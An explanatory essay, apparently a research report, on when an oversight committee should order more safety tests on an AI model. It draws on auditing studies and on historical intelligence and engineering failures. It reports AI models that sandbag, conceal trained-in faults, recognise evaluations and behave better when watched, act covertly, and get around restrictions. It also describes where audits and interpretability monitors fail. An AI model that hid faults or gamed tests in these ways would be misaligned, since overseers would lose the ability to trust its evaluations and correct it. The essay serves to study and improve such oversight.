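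The auditors identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three harmless models as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin flips would average.

Five models and one audit team are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate, and the red team had designed the distractions to cause false alarms. Still, an audit that flagged half of the dangerous models and all of the harmless ones would be worse than useless, because a flagged model would be more likely to be harmless than an unflagged one. Someone who heard only about the dangerous models would think the test was moderately good.

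The auditors were able to restore a sandbagging model to full performance by training it on a single correct answer from the test. Harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement was poor evidence that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a capability evaluation, because the overseer can train the model first and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability may be harder to bring out when a model has its own reasons for hiding it than when it is locked with a password.

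Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator search each model 16 times with each set of tools. Its success depended heavily on how they had trained the fault into the model. On the easiest group, which had learned the fault from documents describing it, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over the tools. On the hardest group, which had learned the fault from examples and been trained more strongly to conceal it, the investigator succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

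The committee's assumed 60% could therefore be badly wrong for a fault that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also uses auditing exercises to measure interpretability tools, says it is unclear whether results from such exercises carry over to naturally occurring behaviour.

If the real sensitivity were 22%, a clean result would lower the probability of danger only from 1% to about 0.8%. The test would still be worth about 1.2 units, slightly more than the 1 unit it costs, because an alarm would raise the probability to 4.3%, enough for the committee to hold the model back. An insensitive test can therefore be worth ordering even though a clean result from it is only weak evidence of safety.

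### How reliable interpretability tools are

An interpretability audit is appealing here because a model that has learned to conceal a fault in conversation may still show it internally. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The tool translates a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, into sentences. One part writes a description of the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The developers train both parts together to make the reconstruction accurate.

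The tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and the tool often makes up details. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool's descriptions get the general topic right about 64% of the time and specific quotes or numbers right 24% of the time. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators using the tool without seeing the training data identified the underlying cause of the misalignment in 12% of runs. Investigators that used conversation or an older interpretability tool almost never did.

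Finding a problem in 12% of runs is a real improvement on finding it in almost none, but a clean result from such a test is barely reassuring. Even if the tool never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce the odds of danger by only 12%. Some tools do raise false alarms. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internals to make them more honest, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

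The people who build these tools are cautious about them too. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from mainly seeking a full understanding of neural networks towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that turn internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors that the company runs on its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

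An interpretability audit is much better at finding evidence of a fault than at ruling one out, because auditors lack a complete account of how the model works. With such an account, they might be able to show that the model has no hidden goal.

### Models that recognise tests

METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's translation tool gives some idea of how common such awareness is. According to The Decoder, the tool detected unspoken recognition of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned the possibility. The blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that, in Anthropic's figures, the tool found signs that Claude took the situation for an evaluation on 26% of a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These rates are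 inexact because the tool makes up details, but the difference between tests and real use is large.

Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research examined this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder, the models acted covertly more often when the researchers removed signs of test awareness, and less often when they added them. So at least part of those models' good behaviour in tests was a response to being tested.

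Testers can sometimes catch this by reading a model's reasoning, but that is becoming harder. Lindsey cites evidence from the reports companies published with their models in 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

As in the earlier example of tests that share a flaw, repetition can't expose models that recognise the test and behave well in it. If they make up a share *w* of dangerous models, the others do harm on a share *q* of requests and safe models always pass, then *n* clean results multiply the odds of danger by:

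*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

However large *n* becomes, this can't fall below *w*.

Evaluation awareness also makes positive controls less trustworthy. Suppose testers measured a sensitivity of 60% on a faulty model that doesn't recognise tests. If half of all dangerous models recognise tests and behave safely during them, the true sensitivity is about 30%. A clean result would then leave the probability of danger at 0.74%, instead of 0.42%. An overseer can learn more by checking whether the model behaves differently when it doesn't recognise the test. Recognition itself should not count as an alarm, since a harmless model can also notice that it is being tested.

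### Choosing a test with different errors

After a clean result, a new test's value depends on how often it would catch a dangerous model that had passed the earlier ones. A test that is weaker on average can therefore still be the better choice. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that stages long conversations with a model. The investigator's overall success rate with Petri was 30.9%, somewhat lower than with ordinary chat. But it discovered excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. Chat worked better for discovering a hidden concern with animal welfare, with 60 successes compared with 37 with Petri.

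If an audit by chat has found nothing and the overseer is worried about deference, the next audit should use Petri. If the runs were independent, a second search by chat would catch about 27% of the cases the first one missed, and Petri would catch about 64%. Both figures are probably too high, because the models that escape the first search tend to be harder to catch.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether a model's hidden behaviour is easier to detect in a copy. They took 14 of the models with hidden behaviours and, for each, trained a version without the behaviour to imitate its answers to ordinary chat requests. These copies picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. When asked directly, the original models admitted the behaviour 22% of the time on average, and the copies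 65% at the most revealing point in their training. An AI auditor that saw only three answers and didn't know what to look for identified at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time for the copies and 38% for the originals.

Prasanna and colleagues also measured false confessions in a copy of a model with no hidden behaviour. The copy confessed at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours, but 16.5% of the time for the other two, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment. The higher rate apparently arose because a model pressed to name a secret goal will often invent one. A confession to self-promotion is therefore much weaker evidence than a confession to most of the other behaviours.

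A copy too weak to recognise tests might expose a fault that a stronger original could hide. The experiment doesn't show that it would, because the originals had learned to deny their faults but not to spot tests. The gains also largely disappeared when the copy came from a different base model, and they were smaller for models trained more strongly to conceal their faults.

The committee can choose its next test by listing the ways in which a dangerous model might have passed the company's tests:

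| How it might have passed | A more useful next test than a repeat |
|---|---|
| It plants weaknesses too rarely for the testers to see one | Jobs that give it more reason or opportunity to do so |
| It does so only on long jobs | The reviewer's three weeks of long jobs |
| It conceals the tendency when questioned | An audit of a weaker copy, or of its internals |
| It recognises tests | Closely checked work for a few real customers |

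Testing the model on live customer jobs gives it little reason to suspect a test, but a planted weakness could reach a customer if the checkers miss it. Replaying jobs that customers have already finished would avoid that risk, though the model may notice that the work is old.

The reviewer's plan addresses the length of the jobs but not the risk that the model will recognize the test, so building the long jobs from real customers' work would improve it. Before the three weeks begin, the reviewer should also run part of the test on a model that the company has trained to plant weaknesses and on several that it hasn't, without telling the people checking the code which is which. If they can't identify the model trained to plant weaknesses, the committee should ask for a better test before paying for this one.

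## Two intelligence decisions: Cuba in 1962 and Israel in 1973

Governments face the committee's problem when their intelligence experts conclude that an enemy is unlikely to do something dangerous. Someone must then decide whether gathering more evidence is worth the money, risk or loss of secrecy, which is called a collection decision. American officials had to make one about Cuba in 1962, and Israeli officials had to make one about Egypt in 1973. In both cases, most of the experts wrongly thought the danger was improbable.

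### Missile defences in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began sending large shipments of arms to Cuba. The United States kept watch with the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that crossed the island about twice a month. On August 29 a U-2 photographed eight sites under construction in western Cuba for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, according to *Memorandum from McCone, February 27*, a background paper that CIA director John McCone circulated the following year. A flight on September 5 found three more sites in central Cuba.

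The SA-2 could shoot down a plane but could not hit an American city, and the Soviet Union had already supplied it to other friendly countries. Most officials therefore thought they could deal with the discovery slowly, but McCone disagreed. Since August 10 he had been warning colleagues that the Soviet Union might put medium-range ballistic missiles in Cuba that could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) quotes his reaction to the SA-2s: "They're not putting them in to protect the cane cutters." He thought they were there to stop the U-2 from photographing what came next. By then he had left Washington to get married, and he spent most of September on honeymoon in France.

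### The limits on U-2 flights

On September 10 senior officials met at the White House to decide where the U-2 could fly. They had good reasons to be nervous. A U-2 had strayed over Soviet territory on August 30, another had just disappeared over China, and an SA-2 missile had brought one down over the Soviet Union in 1960. Congressional elections were two months away, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that losing a U-2 over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and calls at home to invade the island.

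Some officials also distrusted the people who wanted to fly. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the flight planners whether any of them might want to provoke an incident. The question offended them, but it had some basis. In August McCone had suggested faking an attack on the American base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro.

The CIA wanted long flights over the parts of Cuba that the two earlier missions had missed, but Rusk got them replaced with four short ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross the island quickly, well away from the known SA-2 sites. None would go near the defended west of the island, where the Soviet Union was about to install the first of its ballistic missiles.

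Cloud made the delay worse, because the CIA launched a U-2 only when it expected less than 25% cloud cover. In *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review written for McCone a month after the missiles were discovered, Lehman (1962) counted 26 days from the first possible flight to the last of the four, with bad weather on 20 of them. If six days in 26 are clear, and one day's weather doesn't affect the next, a single flight has to wait about four days on average, and four flights about 17. This is only a rough guide, because good and bad weather come in spells, but splitting one mission into four clearly created more chances for cloud to cause delays.

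McCone's paper attributed the delay solely to the weather. Weather may explain why the four flights took so long, but it doesn't explain why nobody photographed western Cuba, because the flights were routed elsewhere.

### An estimate without dissent

On September 19, 1962, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved without dissent a joint assessment, Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62. The published text, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), concluded that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Castro from an American attack. It accepted that ballistic missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would require far more willingness to take risks than Soviet leaders had shown.

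This estimate came nine days after the limits on flights, so it could not have caused them, although people sometimes tell the story that way. Lehman found no sign that anyone later cited it as an argument against flying. But expert opinion probably helped keep the limits in place. When McCone complained to Bundy on October 5 that the CIA could no longer tell whether offensive missiles were arriving, Bundy answered that he didn't think the Soviets would go that far.

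The agencies had sensible grounds for their view. The Soviet Union had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory, and the CIA's 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962 were all false or misreadings of something else. Sherman Kent, who led the board that drafted the estimate, defended it on similar grounds in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He thought two or three of the more than a thousand reports from people on the ground over six months should have made analysts pause, but none of those had arrived by September 19. He also warned that analysts who always predict the worst soon lose their audience. He admitted one failure of imagination: "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

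Lehman was less forgiving and thought the analysts had given too little weight to the speed of the build-up. They had also missed a recent change in Soviet behaviour. In August, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, notes that nobody seems to have checked the assumption that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro.

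Kent's defence of the estimate is fairly persuasive, but it has little bearing on whether to fly over Cuba. If ground reports were nearly always wrong and photographs could show which ones were right, that was a reason to take photographs, even for someone who did not believe that the missiles were coming. Marshall Carter, who was running the CIA in McCone's absence, understood this. At the meeting that approved the estimate, he argued that collection had to continue, because otherwise "the president would never know when the point of decision was reached".

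### McCone's reasoning and his luck

The State Department's *Editorial Note* lists, in order, the cables in which McCone argued his case from France. On September 7 he urged frequent flights and mentioned a "hunch" about portable short-range missiles. On September 10 he wrote that such expensive defences were hard to explain unless they were meant to hide something, such as medium-range missiles that would arrive later. The CIA's estimators replied the next day that other explanations were more reasonable. He repeated his concern on September 13, and on September 16 he warned that the United States might be unable to detect missiles once the defences could keep its planes away. After reading the estimate, he objected on September 20 that a base in Cuba would be so useful in bargaining that Soviet leaders might take unexpected risks to get one.

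His argument about the SA-2s had some merit, but it was weaker than he thought. Suppose the Soviet Union would certainly install SA-2s before bringing in ballistic missiles, and had a one-in-three chance of installing them if it only wanted to arm an ally. The discovery then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so someone who had put the probability of ballistic missiles at 2% should have raised it to about 6%, which is enough to justify looking again but not to be sure the missiles were coming.

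McCone was also lucky. Holland notes that the SA-2s were there to protect the missiles from air attack, not to stop U-2 reconnaissance. Khrushchev wrongly believed that camouflage would hide the missiles, and Soviet commanders did not switch on the full air-defence network until late October. McCone expected the missiles to arrive after the defences were finished, but the first ones had probably arrived by mid-September, while he was still writing his cables. He may also have been wrong about the motive. According to Smith, Khrushchev mainly feared an American invasion of Cuba, which is closer to the agencies' explanation than to McCone's.

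The best part of his reasoning was that the chance to look might soon disappear, which made a flight in September worth more than the same flight in November. This did not depend on luck, because it would have been true even if the Soviet Union had never sent ballistic missiles.

### Finding the missiles

Recognisable missile equipment reached the area around San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on about September 17. Cubans had seen some of it on the way. One saw a convoy in Havana on September 12 carrying long objects under canvas, and the CIA circulated a report of this on September 21. A second report, of a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, arrived on September 27. CIA analysts matched the two reports and by October 3 had marked the area as a priority for photography.

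Holland's study of what Republicans called the "photo gap" shows that the process was messier than a story of this detective work overcoming the officials' caution. The CIA officers who had picked out San Cristóbal were so worried that the White House would dismiss them as troublemakers that they asked a colonel in another agency to make the request. McCone, meanwhile, was fighting on principle to lift the restrictions. On October 4 he confronted a group of senior officials with the fact that no plane had covered western Cuba for over a month. They argued about whether any restriction existed, since nobody had put one in writing. On October 9 they approved a single quick flight over the west, with more to follow only if it drew no fire.

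The participants did not agree on what that flight was for. Lehman wrote that its main purpose was to photograph San Cristóbal. McCone insisted in December 1962 that suspicion of missiles was not why the plane had gone there, yet according to his background paper two months later, planners had drawn the route both to test the SA-2s and to cover the suspicious area. Lehman's account isn't neutral either. He changed this point between drafts, and he mentioned in his covering note an attempt to "write around the President's role".

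The plane finally flew on October 14 and took 928 photographs in six minutes. The next afternoon, analysts found the missiles. By October 20 the CIA thought the most advanced site might be ready to fire. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed President Kennedy's situation. Holland replies that finding them a week or ten days later might have changed it a great deal, because Kennedy would have had no time to deliberate before some were operational. Both could be right, because if information already arrives before a deadline, getting it even earlier may help little.

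### Whether the flight was worth the risk

At the October 9 meeting a CIA officer put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. We can use this figure to see how likely the missiles had to be for the flight to make sense. Let *K* be the harm from losing a plane, and *L* the extra harm from finding the missiles only once they were ready to fire. If *p* is the probability that the missiles are there and *s* the chance that the flight would reveal them, the flight is worthwhile when:

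*psL* > *K*/6

This is the earlier value formula with a negligible false-alarm rate, since a clear photograph of a missile site is hard to mistake for anything else. Suppose *s* is 80%, allowing for clouds, camouflage and the loss of the plane:

| Probability of missiles | How much worse late discovery must be than losing a plane |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 times |
| 1% | about 21 times |
| 0.1% | about 208 times |

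Someone who accepted the experts' view and put the probability of missiles at 1% could still favour the flight if nuclear missiles ready to fire were at least 21 times as bad as a lost plane and the row that followed. Rusk and Bundy could have replied that a lost plane might itself start a war. If the missiles were only twice as bad as a lost plane, they had to be more than about 10% likely to justify the flight. The disagreement was therefore at least as much about the harm from a shootdown as about Soviet intentions. On October 27 an SA-2 shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy did not retaliate, which suggests that a shootdown did not have to lead to war, though nobody could have counted on his restraint in September.

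The one-in-six figure was probably for a long flight across the island. A quick crossing would have been safer, which makes the September limits harder to defend.

Because of those limits, the September flights could not have photographed San Cristóbal. Their failure to find ballistic missiles was therefore equally likely whether or not there were any in western Cuba, a likelihood ratio of 1. Officials still used the photographs to answer critics in Congress and the press. On September 17, a week after helping to cut the coverage, Rusk assured senators that the government had "very firm information indeed" about missile sites.

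### Israel's listening devices

In 1973, Israeli leaders were reassured by secret listening devices that were not switched on. Israel's military intelligence directorate, under Eli Zeira, believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft and missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. In case this was wrong, Israel had a set of listening devices in Egypt known as the "special means of collection". Officials still keep the details secret, but Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* gives the journalist Howard Blum's description of battery-powered devices on telephone and cable lines outside Cairo, which could also pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. The batteries ran down quickly, and replacing them would take a commando raid. If the Egyptians found the devices, they could remove them or use them to feed Israel false information.

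That summer Egypt got hold of some Israeli equipment. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), which summarises research by the political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph, identifies it as one of the devices, while Israel Hayom describes it as equipment with no direct link to the devices. Afterwards operators switched the devices on only for short checks every few weeks, and only Zeira could authorise full use.

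On October 1 Egypt began a large military exercise along the Suez Canal. Menachem Digli, who ran the directorate's collection department, asked Zeira two or three times a day to turn the devices on. Digli did not expect a war either. According to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, Digli told the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, that the situation was unusual and that Israel should make full use of what it had. His position was much like that of the reviewer, who thinks the model is probably fine.

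Zeira kept refusing. Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports that he would turn the devices on only in "a situation of uncertainty", and he felt no uncertainty for most of that week. He had seen Egypt mass troops for exercises in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. Yet he also told the commission that the devices were his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. These statements conflict, because someone who checks only when uncertain won't check when he is confident but mistaken.

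His fear of exposing the devices deserves more sympathy, because using them during every exercise might have left Israel without them when it needed them most. But his decision is still hard to justify with numbers. Suppose a week of listening had a 10% chance of exposing the devices, and losing them was a hundredth as bad as a surprise attack. The expected loss from listening would then be a thousandth of the harm from a surprise attack. If the devices had a 50% chance of giving a warning that averted that harm, turning them on was worthwhile if the probability of war exceeded 0.2%. With only a 5% chance of a useful warning, the threshold would be 2%.

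### Who knew that the devices were off

On the morning of October 5, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan asked Zeira whether the chatter on the Egyptian lines was at all unusual. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. Dayan later testified that he had been certain the devices were on, as did David Elazar, the chief of staff. Elazar had reportedly asked Zeira twice whether he was using all his sources, and Zeira said he was.

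If Zeira's superiors did believe this, they were worse off than if the devices had never existed. Suppose a minister puts the probability of war at 20% and thinks a working device would warn of 80% of real attacks and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when no attack is coming. If the minister wrongly believes the device is switched on, its silence would lower the estimate to 5%, when it should stay at 20%.

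People who have studied the case disagree about who was to blame. Bar-Joseph thinks that Zeira knew his superiors were mistaken and deliberately didn't correct them. Zeira told the commission that he had not been referring to the devices when he answered Dayan, and that he didn't usually report his own decisions to his superiors. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Adam Raz agrees that Zeira misled his superiors but argues that Dayan probably knew the truth. Raz says Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first so that Israel could settle on a new defensive line. The article's abstract gives a motive for Dayan but no direct proof of what he knew, and Dayan's own testimony contradicts Raz's account.

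Even the facts are disputed. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated the devices, says Zeira allowed only a technical check on the night of October 4, which ended hours before Dayan asked his question. Zeira said in 2013 that he had a document showing the devices ran for more than nine hours that night and picked up nothing important. The historian Yigal Kipnis, who has seen classified records, supports Zeira's account. If Zeira and Kipnis are right, Zeira's answer to Dayan was closer to the truth, but the devices had still been off for most of the week.

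### Whether the devices would have warned in time

Israeli leaders expected the devices to give at least 48 hours' warning. Much of this confidence came from May 1973, when the devices had helped to show that an Egyptian build-up was only an exercise. This was evidence that the devices rarely gave false alarms, but nobody knew how reliably they would detect preparations for a real war, because nobody had yet seen them do so.

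The intelligence officers who worked on Egypt still disagree about what the devices revealed or could have revealed. Uri Naaman recalls that when the devices finally came on, hours before the war, they confirmed that the Egyptians were preparing to fight. Zeira testified that the devices gave no sign of war until it started. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for electronic intelligence on Egypt, says they had no chance of revealing anything new. Kipnis adds that the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the final order on paper. Bar-Joseph answers that people with experience of the devices must have had good reason to trust them.

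A warning would also have had to change what the leaders did. In *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, Oren (2023) points out that about 36 hours before the attack, the leaders set aside Zeira's "low probability" estimate and began to assume that war might be close. They still did not call up the reserves, because they trusted the regular army to hold the line. If Oren is right, an ambiguous warning on October 5 would have helped little, but a clear one on October 3, when the Egyptian and Syrian staffs confirmed the plan, might have helped much more. The war killed 2,656 Israelis, and nobody can say how many of them the devices would have saved. Digli's request was still a good one, because listening risked little compared with what it might have prevented.

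### Team B

Dissenters look good in the Cuban and Israeli cases but bad in the Team B exercise of 1976. Critics of the CIA believed it was underestimating the Soviet Union, and they had some grounds, since its analysts had predicted too few Soviet missiles in the 1960s. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders produce rival assessments. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims, and its organisers deliberately chose people who took a pessimistic view of them.

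The panel predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. The panel also looked for signs that the Soviet Union could track American submarines without using sound. It found none, yet its members suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such a system. If finding evidence of the system would have made it more probable, finding none had to make it at least slightly less probable.

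Bush gave the critics the same files that the CIA had and let them write their own conclusions. McCone and Digli had instead asked for new evidence that could have proved them wrong. An overseer who wants to take a minority seriously risks much less by granting a request like theirs.

### The inspections in Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This time the experts mostly agreed that the danger was real, and the government did send people to look. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November and carried out hundreds of inspections. They found some empty chemical warheads and some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence that Iraq had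 revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the other inspections, said the remaining work would take months. Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began on March 20. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Officials had a good reason to discount the inspectors' failure to find weapons. In the 1990s inspectors had needed about four years to establish that Iraq had run a biological weapons programme, so they could miss things. Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had banned weapons and thought the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them by March if they existed. If the inspectors found none by then, the official's estimate should have fallen only to about 82%. But if several more months would have raised the inspectors' chance of success to 90%, finding none by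 the end of that period should have lowered the estimate to about 47%. That could have changed a decision to go to war, so the remaining inspections were very valuable.

Some officials went further and took the failure to find weapons as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them. No inspection could have reassured officials who reasoned this way, so they had no reason to ask for one. An overseer can guard against this by writing down, before a test begins, how far a clean result would lower their estimate of the risk.

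### The dissenters people remember

Historians write about McCone because the missiles were there, but they seldom write about the people behind the 211 earlier reports, some of whom were probably just as sincere. This can make dissenters seem right far more often than they are. Suppose 100 qualified people each warn of a different unlikely danger and five turn out to be right. If people remember those five and only five of the other 95, half of the dissenters they remember were right, although only 5% of all the dissenters were.

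Smith quotes a study's conclusion that McCone's dissent "holds no interesting general lesson for intelligence assessment". That seems right if the lesson would be that leaders should believe people like McCone. In May 1973, Zeira correctly judged war improbable while other commanders were preparing for it. Anyone choosing whom to trust by their last success would have trusted him again in October, when he was wrong.

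However, a dissenter who is wrong 19 times out of 20 can still deserve a check each time if the check takes little time and money and the danger is great. Selective memory therefore weakens the case for believing dissenters more than the case for testing what they suspect. It still makes tests look more useful than they are, because people also forget the ones that used up money and time and found nothing. A fair estimate of how often such checks succeed would need a list of every request, including those that led nowhere, and four famous cases can't provide one. They are more useful for showing how a decision not to check can go wrong, as when Zeira would check only if he himself had doubts.

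### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An AI overseer is in a better position than Kennedy or Zeira in some ways. Kennedy could not make the Soviet ships wait while he decided, but the committee can delay the model's release. A flight over Cuba could have started a war and a listening device could have fallen into Egyptian hands, whereas the reviewer's three weeks of testing involve no comparable danger. Testers can also run copies of a model thousands of times and practise on models with known faults, while Zeira's officers could not rehearse a real Egyptian attack.

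The experts' interests also differ. The American analysts who doubted that there were missiles in Cuba had no financial stake in being believed, although the White House was facing an election. An AI company makes money if its own experts' reassurance leads to a release, so the committee has more reason to want evidence from outside the company.

In other ways the committee's task is harder. Photographs of missile sites are good evidence because farms rarely look like missile sites. A model that leaves a weakness in its code may have done so deliberately or made an ordinary mistake, and auditors have sometimes accused harmless models of hiding something. The missiles were either in Cuba or not, while a model's tendency to misbehave may appear only on certain jobs or change after further training. Kennedy had his answer two days after the flight, but if the reviewer's test raised an alarm,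 the committee might have to rerun it several times before it knew what it had found.

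## Warnings not followed up: Columbia in 2003 and OpenAI in 2026

Kennedy eventually got his photographs of San Cristóbal. In January 2003 engineers at NASA also asked for photographs, of the shuttle Columbia, and a manager had the request cancelled within 90 minutes. In 2026 staff at OpenAI saw models under test getting around their restrictions and let the tests continue. In both cases people had already noticed something wrong, and the question was whether to look more closely.

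### Three requests for images

The space shuttle Columbia took off on January 16, 2003. About 81 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. On February 1, as Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area. The shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts.

NASA staff spotted the strike on film the day after launch but could not see what it had done. One tracking camera had lost sight of the shuttle, another was out of focus and a third showed only the top of the wing. The investigation board's account, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, describes three requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit, which the American military could have taken.

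Bob Page, who led the group reviewing the launch film, made the first request on January 17. He asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew how to approach the military, but Hale did not call the Defense Department until January 22. Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, made the second request on January 21. Some of his employees were on the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, and he passed on their concern to Lambert Austin, another shuttle manager. Austin called the military that day but said he was only gathering information.

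The Debris Assessment Team itself made the third request for images. All its members wanted them, and on January 21 their co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed the request to Paul Shack, an engineering manager. Shack's department was outside the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers later treated the images as something the engineers would like to have, not something the mission needed.

Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, stopped all three requests for images on January 22. After Austin told her about the calls to the military, she asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images, and they all said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and has said she did not know its members wanted the images. NASA's liaison officer then told the military that the agency no longer needed help. Later that morning, Shack told Rocha that the shuttle's managers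 were not asking for outside images. The team took this as a final answer to its own request, although it was partly a response to the other two.

The board also counted at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 19 | Rocha asked by e-mail whether the crew would inspect the wing, and nobody answered. |
| January 21 | Managers discussed the crew's film of the fuel tank, but nobody asked astronaut David Brown for the rest of it. |
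| January 21 | NASA and military imaging staff discussed possible pictures at an unrelated meeting and did nothing more. |
| January 22 | Hale asked the military to start planning, but went outside the official channel, and Ham ended the effort. |
| January 22 | A safety manager heard that the strike was within past experience and did not follow it up. |
| January 22 | NASA's highest-ranking safety official left the decision to the shuttle managers. |
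| January 23 | A mission operations employee offered to pursue images, but Rocha declined because he expected managers to refuse. |
| January 29 | A senior official accepted a military offer of images, but only as a low priority, and nobody took any. |

Brown's film might have shown where the foam came from, but not the wing. The January 29 offer could have produced pictures of the wing, though only three days before the scheduled landing. The official gave the offer low priority because managers had concluded that the strike was not dangerous, a conclusion engineers had reached without pictures.

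### What past landings showed

NASA's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam. Yet debris damaged Columbia on the first shuttle flight in 1981, and workers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-shielding tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how each safe landing made foam loss seem more like a repair problem than a danger to the crew.

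In October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that later damaged Columbia. The film reviewers wanted NASA to class the loss as an anomaly, which would have required the agency to resolve it before flying again. Managers refused, although NASA had classed every other known foam loss from that spot as an anomaly. They scheduled two more missions before the explanation was due, and the second was Columbia's final flight. Anyone who then called the foam strike on Columbia dangerous would have contradicted a review in which many of the same managers had taken part.

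The safe landings proved little under the rule for interpreting clean results. Investigators know of six flights before Columbia's last on which foam came off that part of the tank, but NASA had noticed only four of them. At the usual 5% limit, four safe landings are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 53% per flight, and six with one as high as 39%. These figures are too low because the foam did not always hit the shuttle; the piece from Atlantis hit one of the booster rockets. Shuttles had also returned safely from 111 earlier flights, which would lower the highest compatible chance to 2.7% per flight, but nearly all of those flights involved smaller debris.

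Engineers could inspect the shuttle after each landing, so they had more evidence than a count of safe landings. The largest area of tile damage before 2003 was nine inches long and only half an inch deep. That was reassuring about the tiles, but much less so about the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, which managers simply believed foam could not break.

### A damage model outside its range

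The engineers estimated the damage to Columbia with a Boeing formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into the tiles. Boeing had calibrated it with pieces of about three cubic inches. The foam that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger by the board's best estimate, and 640 times by the team's estimate during the flight.

Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick, which could have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this because Crater had predicted more damage than occurred in tests with small debris, and because it did not account for the tougher bottom layer of each tile. Both were real reasons to expect less damage than the formula predicted, but nobody had tested whether they held for a piece of foam that big.

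The engineers treated a second warning similarly. A related formula for the carbon panels, calibrated with ice in 1984, predicted that debris would break through if it hit at an angle of more than 15 degrees. Of the 15 possible impacts the team considered, only one hit the panels, at an angle of 21 degrees. Foam is lighter than ice, so the team judged that the panels would survive. Some members were uncomfortable with that reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

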